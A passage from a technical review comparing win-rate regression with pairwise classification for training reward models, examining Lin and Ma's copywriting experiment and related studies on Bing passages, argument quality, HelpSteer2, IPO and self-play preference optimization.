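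If the learning rates were chosen by test accuracy, the reported accuracies are too high. The difference in accuracy between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so the best of five equally good runs would be about 0.9 points above their average. Both methods would benefit, so this doesn't necessarily favor regression. Choosing by validation accuracy would avoid the bias but still be unreliable, since an accuracy measured on 408 pairs has a standard error of at least 2.3 points.

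A more serious problem is that Lin and Ma adopted win-rate regression after the Siamese network gave disappointing results on the test set. If those results were partly bad luck, any replacement would tend to look better on the same test set. This could have happened with DeBERTa, whose Siamese network did slightly worse than BART's. If it had matched BART's, the gain from regression would have been 42 pairs instead of 57.

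The results make it more likely than not that regression helped DeBERTa, but they are weak evidence that it improves accuracy in general. The gain was zero with BART and averaged 2.2 points across the two language models.

### GPT-3.5's judgment

Every label in the reward-model experiment came from GPT-3.5, so the experiment measures how well small models predict the labels GPT-3.5 gave its own writing. It doesn't establish Lin and Ma's conclusion that training on win rates leads to "a higher alignment with human judgment".

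Lin and Ma asked people to judge advertising copy, but those tests compared their final text generator with other generators and with human writers. None of the generators was trained with the Siamese reward model. People might prefer the copy from Lin and Ma's system for reasons unrelated to the choice between regression and classification, such as its two other reward models for accuracy and detail.

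GPT-3.5's labels may also have biases, such as a preference for longer summaries or particular adjectives, that one method learns more easily than the other. A model that learned these biases would have higher accuracy in this experiment but could agree less with people. Human judgments on even a few hundred of the test pairs would help to settle this.

Removing cycles makes the labels look more consistent than GPT-3.5's original answers. Some ordering of the summaries could then get every test pair right, so contradictory labels don't explain why the models stayed below 70% accuracy. One likely reason is that the summaries were hard to tell apart, since the same model wrote all of them in the same style and within the same 30-word limit.

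### Possible causes of the DeBERTa gain

If the gain is real, its cause is unknown, but one possibility is overfitting. The training set contained about 2,500 reviews, so if each produced one or two summaries, the average summary appeared in roughly 9 to 18 pairs. Over Lin and Ma's five passes through the data, a Siamese network would process the average summary 45 to 90 times, while a regression model would process it five times. This kind of repetition made InstructGPT's reward model overfit in a single pass. DeBERTa may have been more prone to this than BART. Training accuracy would help test the idea, but Lin and Ma don't report it.

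Another possibility is that win rates give the network a less noisy signal. A single mistaken label trains a Siamese network to rank the wrong summary first, but it changes the win rate of a summary with 18 comparisons by only 1/18. Talebi, Amid and colleagues (2020), in *Rank-smoothed Pairwise Learning In Perceptual Quality Assessment*, make a related argument about judging image quality. Each training step uses only a small batch of pairs rather than the overall ranking, which they argue can lead to worse solutions when labels are noisy.

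They tested a remedy on about 250,000 photos. Each photo was compared with 24 others chosen at random, and at least five people judged each pair. They used all the comparisons to estimate each photo's overall strength, then used these strengths to calculate the probability that one photo in a pair would be preferred to the other. They then trained a Siamese network on a mixture of this probability and the observed share of votes. Accuracy was highest when the two had about equal weight.

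This supports the idea that aggregated scores contain useful information, but it gives less support for replacing the pairs with them. When Talebi and colleagues gave the observed votes no weight, accuracy was lower than with any mixture. Win-rate regression also trains only on aggregated scores, although it uses win rates instead of estimated strengths and never shows the network two items together.

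In the simulations with 500 items, however, the best mixture gave more weight to the aggregated probabilities when each pair had fewer judgments and when a larger share of the pairs had been compared. Lin and Ma appear to have used one judgment per pair and compared many summaries of the same aspect, and both conditions should favor aggregation.

Graded targets might also be easier to learn than binary labels. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) compared regression and classification for process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the final answer. Regression did better on every benchmark when trained on a dataset with three label levels, but on a dataset with only two, the results were nearly identical and classification did slightly better.

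The classifier in the three-level experiment treated neutral steps as correct, so it had less information than the regression model. In Lin and Ma's experiment, by contrast, the win rates come entirely from the binary labels and contain nothing that the Siamese network couldn't have learned from the pairs. If graded targets helped DeBERTa, they did so by making training easier.

A fixed scale could have a similar effect. In a second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models on pairs of responses from the HelpSteer2 dataset. Models that learned both the average of each pair's ratings and the difference between them had an accuracy of 0.681, compared with 0.650 for models that learned only the difference. Accuracy was still 0.664 when the researchers shuffled the averages between prompts, which made them meaningless.

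Win rates also average one half in every fully compared group, whatever the group's quality. The result with shuffled averages therefore suggests that regression could improve accuracy just by keeping the scores in a fixed range. But the HelpSteer experiment suggests otherwise, because its models were slightly more accurate without any target for the average.

There seems to be no published replication of Lin and Ma's comparison. *Ranking Structured Objects with Graph Neural Networks* (2021) is a close analogue. It trained networks to rank graphs (diagrams of connected objects). Some learned to predict each graph's normalized rank, which is essentially its win rate when the comparisons contain no cycles. Others were trained on pairs, and they either matched the regression models or ranked significantly better. The rankings came from exact numerical values, so the pairs contained no mistaken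 labels and regression had no noise to average out. If regression helped DeBERTa by averaging out noise, it should lose its advantage on data like this.

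## Which method does better on other data?

Neither method does consistently better in other experiments. When Potash and colleagues trained the same network both ways on comparisons of search results, the two methods performed almost equally well. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, a model trained on single answers did better than a Bradley-Terry model when many labels were wrong, and worse when few were. Regression outperforms pairwise classification by the most when it is trained on ratings, which contain information that win rates don't.

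### Passages from Bing

Potash and colleagues ran the experiment closest to Lin and Ma's. They needed a model to pick the most convincing passage on each side of a question, such as whether coffee is good for you, for a Bing feature that shows users one passage per side. Five people judged each pair of passages. An algorithm called MACE, which estimates how reliable each annotator is, then combined their answers into one label.

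Their network adds up a passage's word vectors, ignoring word order, and passes the sum through four small layers to get a score. They trained it on the pairs with cross-entropy, on each passage's win rate, or on the passage's PageRank score. They tested it on topics that were not in the training set.

They also tried cleaning the training data, either by dropping pairs whose label was uncertain according to MACE or by dropping all the passages for any query whose comparisons contained a cycle. The table gives Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, averaged over queries. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

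| Training data | Pairs | Pairs, weighted | Win rates | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.419 | 0.445 | 0.442 | 0.408 |
| Without unsure labels | 0.436 | 0.451 | 0.445 | 0.411 |
| Without cycles | 0.464 | 0.458 | 0.456 | 0.392 |
| Without either | 0.431 | 0.455 | 0.431 | 0.399 |

Potash and colleagues conclude that training on pairs outperforms regression on win rates. Their best result came from pairs, at 0.464 against 0.456 for win rates. But without weighting, training on pairs did better on only one of the four versions of the data, the same on another and worse on two.

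Giving more weight to pairs whose labels had high MACE confidence scores changes this result. The weighted model beat win-rate regression on all four versions, by between 0.002 and 0.024. However, the regression model was trained without this confidence information, because Potash and colleagues calculated win rates from the final labels, not from individual votes.

The differences are also tiny. The best unweighted pairwise model put the most convincing passage first for 70.1% of the test queries, and the best win-rate model did so for 69.5%, a difference of four queries out of 659. If two equally good models disagreed on a sixth of the queries, and each query had two passages, the difference between their taus would have a standard deviation of about 0.03. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether pairs or win rates are better.

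The evidence that win rates are better targets than PageRank scores is stronger. Win rates did better on all four versions of the data, by 0.032 to 0.064, although all four comparisons used the same test queries. One likely reason is that many queries had only two passages. In that case, PageRank gives the winner about 2/3 and the loser about 1/3, while their win rates are 1 and 0. PageRank scores also depend on group size, which may have hurt the results because the network's input is a single passage, with no information about how many others it was compared with.

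Bradley-Terry scores are another possible target. ZeroEntropy's *Pairwise Preference* describes zELO, which fits a Bradley-Terry or Thurstone score to each document from many comparisons. It doesn't need every pair, as long as short chains of comparisons connect all the documents. But zELO would work badly on the Bing passages, because a query with two passages and one label has no finite best-fitting scores.

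The Bing test set was unusually easy to rank. Potash and colleagues kept only queries with confident labels and no cycles, which left an average of 2.23 passages per query. The results therefore provide little evidence about ranking long lists or making close comparisons. The researchers also measured only the order of the scores, so the experiment can't confirm Lin and Ma's finding that regression reduces RMSE.

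If regression helps by averaging out mistaken labels, its lead should shrink when noisy data is removed, and the table shows this pattern. On the full data, win-rate regression led unweighted pairwise classification by 0.023. Removing unsure labels reduced the lead to 0.009, removing both unsure labels and cycles eliminated it, and removing only cycles put pairwise classification ahead by 0.008. However, all of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

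### Arguments rated one at a time

Comparing the Bing passages took about 359,000 judgments. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) used comparisons but also tried a method that needs fewer judgments. They collected 6,257 short arguments on 11 controversial subjects, such as vegetarianism and doping in sport, from debate club members and the public. Annotators said whether they would recommend that a friend use each argument unchanged in a speech, and the argument's score was the share who said yes.

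This score resembles a win rate, except that each annotator compares the argument with their own standard instead of with other arguments. It also needs far fewer judgments than comparing every pair would. The largest group had 879 arguments that social media does more harm than good, which would make 385,881 pairs.

The researchers then had annotators compare about 14,000 pairs of arguments for the same side. The argument with the higher individual score won 75% of the time, and 84% of the time when the scores differed by more than 0.5. The researchers had chosen only pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.2, so agreement would probably be lower for random pairs.

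The comparisons were very consistent with one another. Among 892 groups of three arguments with labels for all three pairs, 96.2% contained no cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), compared with the 75% expected from coin flips. Leaving out pairs with similar scores probably also raised this figure, since those pairs are the most likely to produce cycles.

Annotators also agreed more about comparisons than about single arguments, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.42 against 0.10. When new annotators judged 500 of the pairs a few months later, the share of votes for the first argument correlated at 0.81 with the original share. For single arguments, scores from two halves of the annotators correlated at only 0.53. The gap between these correlations exaggerates the difference, because each pair had about 16 judgments, while each half could have as few as seven per argument. The 500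 pairs also came from a set in which at least 70% of annotators had agreed on each pair.

Toledo and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to read two arguments together and choose the better one. They then used this version of BERT to represent single arguments, and trained a small network to predict each argument's score from its representation. They tested the method on their own data and on the UKP corpus. The UKP corpus has no individual ratings, so there the network learned to predict the reference scores, which come from PageRank.

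The table compares their regression models with two models trained on the UKP pairs: the Gaussian process of Simpson and Gurevych and the Siamese network of Gleize and colleagues.

| Model | Trained on | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with ordinary BERT | Reference scores | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Regression with BERT trained on pairs | Pairs, then reference scores | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Gaussian process | Pairs | 0.45 | 0.65 |
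| Siamese network | Pairs | 0.47 | 0.67 |

The best regression model has the highest Pearson correlation, but both regression models have lower Spearman correlations. Regression therefore predicted the spacing of the scores better than their order, much as in Lin and Ma's experiment. This is also to be expected, since only the regression models were trained on the reference scores.

The comparison is still a poor test of the two methods. The best regression model had also learned from pairs, and without that training it lost its lead in Pearson correlation. The models also represent text differently, which can matter just as much. Potash and colleagues' network, which sums word vectors, reached correlations of 0.48 and 0.69 on the same corpus and ordered the arguments better than BERT did.

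Toledo and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of label. When two arguments have very different individual ratings, the higher-rated one usually wins the comparison, so annotators could rate every argument once and then compare only those with similar ratings. This would save labor, but raw win rates would be misleading, as they are whenever items are compared mostly with others of similar quality.

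### Classifying single answers as winners or losers

When each answer appears in only one comparison, as in most preference data for chatbots, win-rate regression amounts to classifying answers as winners or losers. Sun and colleagues propose doing this with an ordinary classifier, after splitting each pair into two separate examples. The classifier sees the prompt and one answer but not the opponent, so the best it can do is to estimate the answer's expected win rate:

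$$P(i\text{ wins})=\mathbb{E}_j\left[\sigma(r_i-r_j)\right],$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's true reward and the average is over its possible opponents $j$.

For example, suppose an answer is equally likely to face opponents with rewards of −2, 0 and 2. Answers with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 then have winning chances of 0.65, 0.79 and 0.89. The classifier's outputs before the logistic function would be 0.62, 1.31 and 2.11. These are smaller than the true rewards but in the same order.

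Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly if a developer uses it to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward would pick the same answer. They call a model order-consistent if it ranks every pair of answers in the same order as the true reward. A Bradley-Terry model is also trained to estimate preference probabilities accurately, which may be harder.

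Their argument for the classifier is that accurate predictions about single answers guarantee accurate rankings. If the classifier gives the winner of a pair more than a 50% chance of winning and the loser less, the winner must have the higher score. It can therefore misorder a pair only if it is wrong about at least one of the two answers, so

$$P(\text{wrong order})\le P(\text{wrong about winner})+P(\text{wrong about loser}).$$

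This bound is correct but very loose. Suppose answers are spread evenly from worst to best, the judge never makes a mistake, and the classifier knows each answer's exact rank. The classifier still wrongly predicts that the winner will lose when both answers are in the bottom half, and that the loser will win when both are in the top half. Each case occurs 25% of the time, so the bound on misordered pairs is 50%, although the classifier orders every pair correctly.

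They also prove that a model that agrees with noisy labels will usually agree with the true order. However, the guarantee holds only if the model agrees with more than 85% of the labels and the annotators are right more than 90% of the time on nearly all pairs. The reward models in Lin and Ma's experiment agreed with 65% to 70% of the labels. So the theory explains why the classifier is a reasonable idea, but we can't use it to predict how well the classifier will do on typical data.

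### Noisy and scarce labels

The experiments are more informative. Sun and colleagues made over 12,000 training runs, using answers from six language models to prompts from two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model replaced the human annotators and supplied the "true" rewards. Labels favored the better of two answers with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference between the answers' rewards and $\beta$ controls how reliable the labels are. They varied $\beta$ from 0.5 to 10, which lowered the share of wrong labels from 38% to 5%, and varied the number of labeled pairs from 5,000 to 40,000.

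The experiments compared a Bradley-Terry network with two classifiers, one a similar network and the other a set of decision trees. Decision trees are easy to use here because a classifier that takes one answer at a time needs no Siamese structure. Each model was tested by having it choose the best of 500 generated answers to each prompt. The measure was how much the true reward of the chosen answer exceeded that of the language model's ordinary answers.

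With 40,000 pairs, the Bradley-Terry model did better than the classifiers when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers' performance fell less as the error rate rose, and they generally did better at higher error rates. They also did better at every number of pairs tested, but those experiments used $\beta=1$, which produces fairly noisy labels, so they don't show that the classifiers would do better with a few thousand cleanly labeled pairs.

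The classifiers' win is surprising because the simulated annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Their advantage can't come from cyclic preferences or any other way in which human preferences violate that model's assumptions.

The labels a classifier trains on depend partly on which answers happen to be paired, since a mediocre answer wins against a bad one and loses to a good one. More reliable annotators don't reduce this noise. The Bradley-Terry model avoids it by using both answers, which gives it an advantage when the labels are clean. This advantage matters less when the labels are mostly noise anyway. That explains why the classifiers catch up with the Bradley-Terry model but not why they overtake it, which might be due to overfitting.

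In the simulation, both answers in a pair also came from the same language model, so the classifiers avoided the bias that uneven opponents can cause. Human mistakes are less random than the simulated ones. If annotators consistently overrate long answers, for instance, averaging over opponents won't remove that bias.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Sun and colleagues also tested comparisons between answers to different prompts. These comparisons could help win-rate regression in particular, because they would put all the answers on one scale and keep the differences in quality between prompts, which win rates normally remove.

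Another reason the researchers expected a benefit is that two answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, which makes labeling mistakes likely, while answers to different prompts tend to differ more. In their theoretical example with normally distributed rewards, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly when $\beta$ times the standard deviation of the rewards is 1, and 77.8% when it is 2.

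In the experiments, cross-prompt comparisons improved both the Bradley-Terry model and the classifiers. They helped most when the two answers to each prompt were similar. The researchers created these similar pairs by generating ten answers and choosing the middle two. When they chose the best and worst instead, cross-prompt comparisons made little difference.

Human annotators probably wouldn't benefit as much. The simulated annotator assigns a reward to every answer, so it can easily compare a recipe with an explanation of a tax rule. A person might find that comparison meaningless, or prefer whichever answer had the more interesting prompt.

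### Training on ratings

A larger test of regression also used chatbot data, but with ratings instead of win rates as the targets. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, point out that regression and Bradley-Terry training usually use different datasets, so a difference in results could come from the data. They therefore collected preferences for the prompts and answers in HelpSteer2, which already had ratings.

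In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) say the two methods performed similarly in that earlier work, which used models with about 70 billion parameters. They then used the same data to train 40 smaller language models, with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, with both methods.

The regression models learned to predict several ratings for each answer, including its correctness, coherence and verbosity. The researchers combined these predictions into a single score with a weighted sum, choosing the weights that ordered the most validation pairs correctly. The regression models therefore made some use of the preferences. The Bradley-Terry models trained only on the preferences, excluding pairs of answers that annotators couldn't tell apart. The researchers tried ten learning rates for each language model and method.

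On RewardBench, regression did better for 37 of the 40 language models. Its average score was 75.6, compared with 62.6 for Bradley-Terry training. This gap is much larger than any in the experiments with win rates.

Some of regression's advantage probably reflects failed Bradley-Terry training. With Falcon3-10B, the largest model, the Bradley-Terry version was right on only 53% of the ordinary chat questions, barely better than guessing, while the regression version was right on 96%. A Bradley-Terry model one-twentieth the size scored 79%. Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry training. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, small Bradley-Terry models trained on binary labels from other data scored 77% and 82% on the same benchmark. The low scores therefore understate how well training on preferences can work, although a method that fails less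 often is still useful.

The gap doesn't shrink for stronger language models in Ahrabian and colleagues' results, although they suggest that it does, which would fit the earlier result at 70 billion parameters. Regression's lead averages only 1 point for the three models with under a billion parameters and 19 points for the eleven with over 8 billion. For Gemma 2 9B, which has the highest regression score, the lead is 16 points. The two methods may have matched at 70 billion parameters because such large models are easier to train on preferences, or because the two teams trained their models differently.

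Even if regression on ratings won a fair comparison, that wouldn't show that regression on win rates would win too, because ratings contain information that comparisons lack. Suppose one prompt has two excellent answers, rated 4 and 3 for helpfulness, and another has two poor ones, rated 1 and 0. Both prompts produce the same preference and the same win rates, 1 and 0. A model trained on the ratings can learn that the losing answer to the first prompt is better than the winning answer to the second. It can also learn from separate ratings of correctness and length that an answer is correct but too long.

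Training a third model on win rates calculated from the HelpSteer2 preferences would directly test whether the advantage comes from regression itself or from the extra information. It would come from regression if the third model did as well as the model trained on ratings, and from the extra information if the third model did no better than the Bradley-Terry model. The experiments on process reward models suggest that it comes from the extra information, since regression beat classification when the labels had three levels but not when they had two.

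### Results by dataset

The margins in this table use different measures, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Data | Regression target | Better at ranking | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Ma, BART | Restaurant summaries | Win rate | Tie | None |
| Lin and Ma, DeBERTa | Restaurant summaries | Win rate | Regression | 4.4 points of accuracy |
| Potash and colleagues, all data | Bing passages | Win rate | Regression | 0.023 in tau |
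| Potash and colleagues, cycles removed | Bing passages | Win rate | Pairs | 0.008 in tau |
| Potash and colleagues, weighted pairs | Bing passages | Win rate | Pairs | 0.002 to 0.024 in tau |
| Toledo and colleagues | UKP arguments | PageRank score | Pairs (Gaussian process) | 0.06 in Spearman correlation |
| Sun and colleagues, under 10% wrong labels | Simulated chatbot preferences | Won or lost | Pairs | Varies by language model |
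| Sun and colleagues, noisier labels | Simulated chatbot preferences | Won or lost | Single-answer classifier | Varies by language model |
| Ahrabian and colleagues, up to 10 billion parameters | HelpSteer2 | Several ratings | Regression | 13 points on RewardBench |
| Wang and colleagues, about 70 billion parameters | HelpSteer2 | Ratings | Neither | Similar performance |

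## How are the scores used to rank candidates and train generators?

A model that scores items one at a time can rank 50 candidates in 50 runs, whichever method trained it. Lin and Ma sort summaries by predicted win rate, and one branch of a Siamese network also scores candidates one at a time. A joint classifier reads two items together, so it needs a run for every pair, and the developer then ranks the candidates by number of wins.

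| Procedure | Runs for $n$ candidates | Runs for 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Sort by predicted win rate | $n$ | 50 |
| Sort by Siamese score | $n$ | 50 |
| Compare all pairs and count wins | $n(n-1)/2$ | 1,225 |

Each joint run also takes longer, because the model reads two items instead of one. If the classifier's answer depends on which item comes first, the developer has to run both orders, which doubles the number of runs to 2,450.

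### Counting wins when the classifier makes mistakes

The extra runs give some protection against mistakes. Suppose the 50 candidates have a true order and the classifier gets 5% of the pairs wrong, or about 61. If these mistakes are random, many cancel out over each candidate's 49 comparisons, and the final ranking misorders only about 35 pairs.

However, one mistake can misorder several pairs. If a classifier wrongly predicts that restaurant summary C beats A, then A, B and C all have two wins, and an unlucky tie-break can put them in the order C, B, A, which gets all three pairs wrong.

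This can't get much worse. If the classifier gets $e$ pairs wrong, sorting by wins misorders at most $4e$ pairs. To see why, let $w_i$ be the number of wins that item $i$ should have, $\hat w_i$ the number it gets, and $r_i$ the number that matches its place in the final ranking ($n-1$ for first place and 0 for last). Each mistake takes one win from the better item and gives it to the worse one, so the differences between $\hat w_i$ and $w_i$ add up to at most $2e$. Sorting matches places to win counts as closely as possible, so the differences between $r_i$ and $\hat w_i$ can't add up to more than that either. Therefore

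$$\sum_i |r_i-w_i|\le\sum_i|r_i-\hat w_i|+\sum_i|\hat w_i-w_i|\le 4e,$$

and a ranking never misorders more pairs than this total displacement. With 61 mistakes the limit is 244 pairs, or 20% of them. That is a weak guarantee, but it holds for any pattern of mistakes, including a consistent bias towards long answers.

### Fewer comparisons

Developers can often avoid most of the 1,225 runs by giving each candidate ten random opponents. This takes 250 runs but makes the win rates noisier. By Shah and Wainwright's analysis, the smallest quality gap that counting wins can reliably detect is then about 2.2 times as large as with all 49 opponents.

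Merge sort, a standard sorting algorithm, needs at most 237 comparisons to rank 50 items, because it infers the remaining results from those it already has. If A beats B and B beats C, it ranks A above C without comparing them. This shortcut works only if the classifier's answers contain few cycles and few mistakes, since no later comparison corrects an early error.

A developer who needs only the best of 50 candidates could run a knockout tournament, which takes 49 comparisons. The best candidate has to win up to six rounds, so a classifier with a 5% error rate has up to a 26% chance of eliminating it. A safer plan is to score each candidate separately, then compare every pair among the top ten. This takes 50 short runs and 45 long ones, and it fails only if the best candidate misses the top ten or loses in the pairwise comparisons.

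### Thresholds and sums

Recalibration keeps the items in the same order, so it never changes which candidate ranks first, but it can change which items pass a threshold. Suppose a website publishes only copy that scores above 0.7. With the half-trained Siamese scores from earlier, one of the four restaurant summaries passes. If the developer adds 3 to every score before applying the logistic function, all four pass. A threshold on win rates has a clear meaning if the predictions are accurate, because copy above 0.7 should then beat at least 70% of its comparison group.

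Recalibration also matters when a developer adds several rewards together, because the scale of a Siamese score can change which candidate has the highest total. Suppose copy X scores 0.9 for attractiveness and 0.5 for faithfulness to the source, while copy Y scores 0.6 and 0.7. X has the higher total, at 1.4 against 1.3. If a different attractiveness model ranks them the same way but gives X 0.6 and Y 0.525, the totals become 1.1 and 1.225, and Y wins. The score's missing zero doesn't affect the ranking, because adding a constant to every attractiveness score raises both totals equally.

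### Lin and Ma's copywriter

Lin and Ma used a sum of this kind to train their copywriting system. They started with BART-large, fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's summaries, and continued with proximal policy optimization (PPO). In this form of reinforcement learning, the generator writes some copy, and each update raises the probability of copy that earned more reward than expected, within a limit on how far one update can go. The reward for copy $y$ about aspect $k$ of review $x$ was

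$$R=r_a+r_v+r_i-\log\frac{\theta(y\mid x,k)}{\theta_{\text{old}}(y\mid x,k)}.$$

Here $r_a$ is the win rate predicted by the DeBERTa regression model, and $r_v$ measures whether the review logically supports the copy. The information reward $r_i$ is based on a list of questions, such as how a dish looks. It is the share of the questions answered in the copy that are also answered in the review. The last term penalizes the generator for assigning copy a much higher probability than it did before reinforcement learning.

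All three rewards have a weight of 1, but they don't have equal influence because their scales differ. The information reward ranges from 0 to 1, as does the win rate that the regression model is trained to predict. The faithfulness reward is a logit, a classifier's raw output before it is converted to a probability, and has no fixed range. Increasing that logit by 2 therefore adds more to the total reward than raising the predicted win rate from 0 to 1.

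The attractiveness reward still had a visible effect. Lin and Ma trained three more generators, each without one of the rewards, and asked people to compare each generator's copy with the full system's. The table shows the full system's net preference, which is the percentage of judgments in its favor minus the percentage against it.

| Reward removed | Attractiveness | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
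| Attractiveness | 14.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Faithfulness | 8.3 | 14.0 | 6.7 |
| Information | −2.0 | 8.7 | 2.3 |

Removing the predicted win rate from the reward lowered attractiveness by 14.0 points and did not lower faithfulness. The full system scored 15.0 points higher on attractiveness than the generator without any reinforcement learning, so nearly all of the gain seems to depend on this reward. But removing the faithfulness reward also made the copy less attractive, which suggests that the rewards don't act separately.

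The evidence is moderately strong. The percentages in the paper fit 300 judgments, or three for each of 100 reviews. The standard error of a net preference would be about 5 points if the judgments were independent, and about 9 if the three judges of each pair always agreed. The net preference of 14.0 points is therefore 1.5 to 2.6 standard errors from zero. Since none of the generators used the Siamese network's score as a reward, the experiment doesn't compare regression with classification.

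### Bounded and unbounded rewards

A win rate can't exceed 1, while a Bradley-Terry score can grow without limit. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show how this affects the generator. They write the goal of training as

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y')\big)\right]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

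where $y$ is an answer from the generator $\pi$ and $y'$ is one from a fixed comparison group. The KL term measures how far the generator has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets the strength of that penalty. The function $\Psi$ determines how much each level of preference is worth.

If $\Psi$ leaves the win probability $p$ unchanged, the generator maximizes its answers' expected win rate. If $\Psi$ converts $p$ to the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of $y$ beating $y'$ equal $s_y-s_{y'}$. Averaging these differences over the comparison group gives the score of $y$ minus a constant, which is the usual RLHF reward.

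In both cases, the best generator produces each answer with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\mathbb{E}[\Psi]/\tau}.$$

The table compares two answers that the reference model produces equally often, both judged against the same opponent. It shows how many times as often the trained generator produces the better answer as the worse one. The penalty is $\tau=1$ for log-odds and $\tau=1/4$ for win rates, so that a small change in win rate near one half has the same effect under both rewards.

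| Win rates of the two answers | Win rate as reward | Log-odds as reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| 0.90 and 0.99 | 1.43 | 11.0 |
| 0.99 and 0.999 | 1.04 | 10.1 |

The choice of reward hardly matters for win rates near one half. Near 0.99, the log-odds reward makes the generator choose an answer with a win rate of 0.999 ten times as often as one with a win rate of 0.99, although the two answers would have different results in only about one comparison in a hundred. The log-odds reward increases as much from 0.99 to 0.999 as it does from 0.50 to 0.91.

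A developer could want this. If losing a comparison means an answer was dangerous, reducing losses from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 is a large improvement. But telling these rates apart takes thousands of comparisons, so a log-odds reward may amplify differences that the data can't support.

The problem is worst when one answer wins every comparison. Its lead in log-odds is then infinite, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the best generator never produces the losing answer, however strong the penalty. An answer can easily win every comparison by chance, since one that wins 80% of the time has a 51% chance of winning all three of its comparisons. With win rates as the reward, the penalty still has an effect. If the comparison group contains the two answers in equal numbers and identical answers tie, their win rates are 0.75 and 0.25, and with $\tau=1$ the generator produces the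 losing answer 38% of the time.

Standard RLHF partly escapes this problem because reward models don't fit their data perfectly, so their scores stay finite. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the generator on pairs without a separate reward model, loses this protection. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore propose a method called IPO, which also trains directly on pairs but maximizes the expected win rate. In the notation of *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, the loss for a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$ is

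$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}-\frac12\right)^2,$$

where $\beta$ plays the role of $\tau$. The loss is lowest when the winner has gained a fixed amount on the loser. Any further gain increases it, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling.

After training a separate reward model, a developer can choose either win rates or log-odds scores as rewards. They can calculate expected win rates from Bradley-Terry scores, or take the log-odds of predicted win rates.

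### Maximizing a system's win rate

A system's win rate against a comparison group is the average of its answers' win rates against that group. Reinforcement learning on predicted win rates therefore directly maximizes the figure developers usually report.

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) argues that this is the right target, because a form of win rate is the only evaluation of a generator that is grounded in preference data. Comparisons record which answers people preferred and how often each answer appeared, but they contain no absolute measure of quality. In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, methods that maximize the win rate directly did worse than expected, which they attribute to the difficulty of the optimization. Training may not reach an objective's best solution, so a developer can't choose between training methods by their objectives alone.

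### When the generator outgrows its comparison group

Another limitation of a fixed win-rate model is that its comparison group never changes. Suppose every answer in the group has a Bradley-Terry score of 0, and after training, the generator writes answers with scores of 3 and 4. Their win rates against the group are 0.95 and 0.98. A prediction error of 0.05 would hide this difference, even though the better answer would beat the other 73% of the time. Against an opponent with a score of 3.5, the same answers would have win rates of 0.38 and 0.62, a difference much larger than the prediction error.

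The old group can also favor the wrong answer. In the earlier example of X, Y and Z, Y ranks above X only because of its record against Z. Once the generator stops producing answers like Z, that record no longer matters, but a fixed win-rate model will still score Y higher. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same comparisons also has this problem.

The network also has to score answers unlike any in its training data. The reward model for copywriting learned only from GPT-3.5's summaries, and the finished generator beat GPT-3.5 on attractiveness by a net 10 points. That lead is small, so the reward was probably still informative, but longer training would take the generator further from those summaries.

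In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) give the clearest evidence that old reward models cause harm. They trained simulated robots with a Bradley-Terry reward model that kept learning from new comparisons. When they froze the reward model partway through training, the robots' performance consistently declined. A frozen win-rate model would also have difficulty with new behavior, and its comparison group would be outdated.

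### Win rates among current samples

A developer can keep the comparison group up to date by calculating win rates during training. Swamy and colleagues do this with a method called Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which has no reward model. The system produces several attempts at a task, a judge compares them, and each attempt's reward is the share of the others that it beats. In their theoretical version, the generator changes at each step according to

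$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta w_t(y)},$$

where $w_t(y)$ is the win rate of $y$ against the current generator and $\eta$ is the size of the step. This resembles the best generator under a bounded reward, except that the current generator replaces both the reference model and the comparison group, and the update repeats.

The method doesn't require a consistent order of preference. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of all the generators over training approaches a "minimax winner", which is the maximal lottery that Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend for cyclic preferences. Swamy and colleagues tested this with three options and three groups of people whose combined preferences formed a cycle. SPO found almost exactly the right mixture of options, while training with a reward model typically settled on a single option.

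The guarantee applies to the average, so an individual generator may keep moving around the cycle. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot had to choose where to stand, and each direction lost to the one next to it, so the robot kept traveling in circles as training went on. The practical version of SPO keeps the generator that does best on validation data, and that generator may be only one point on the circle.

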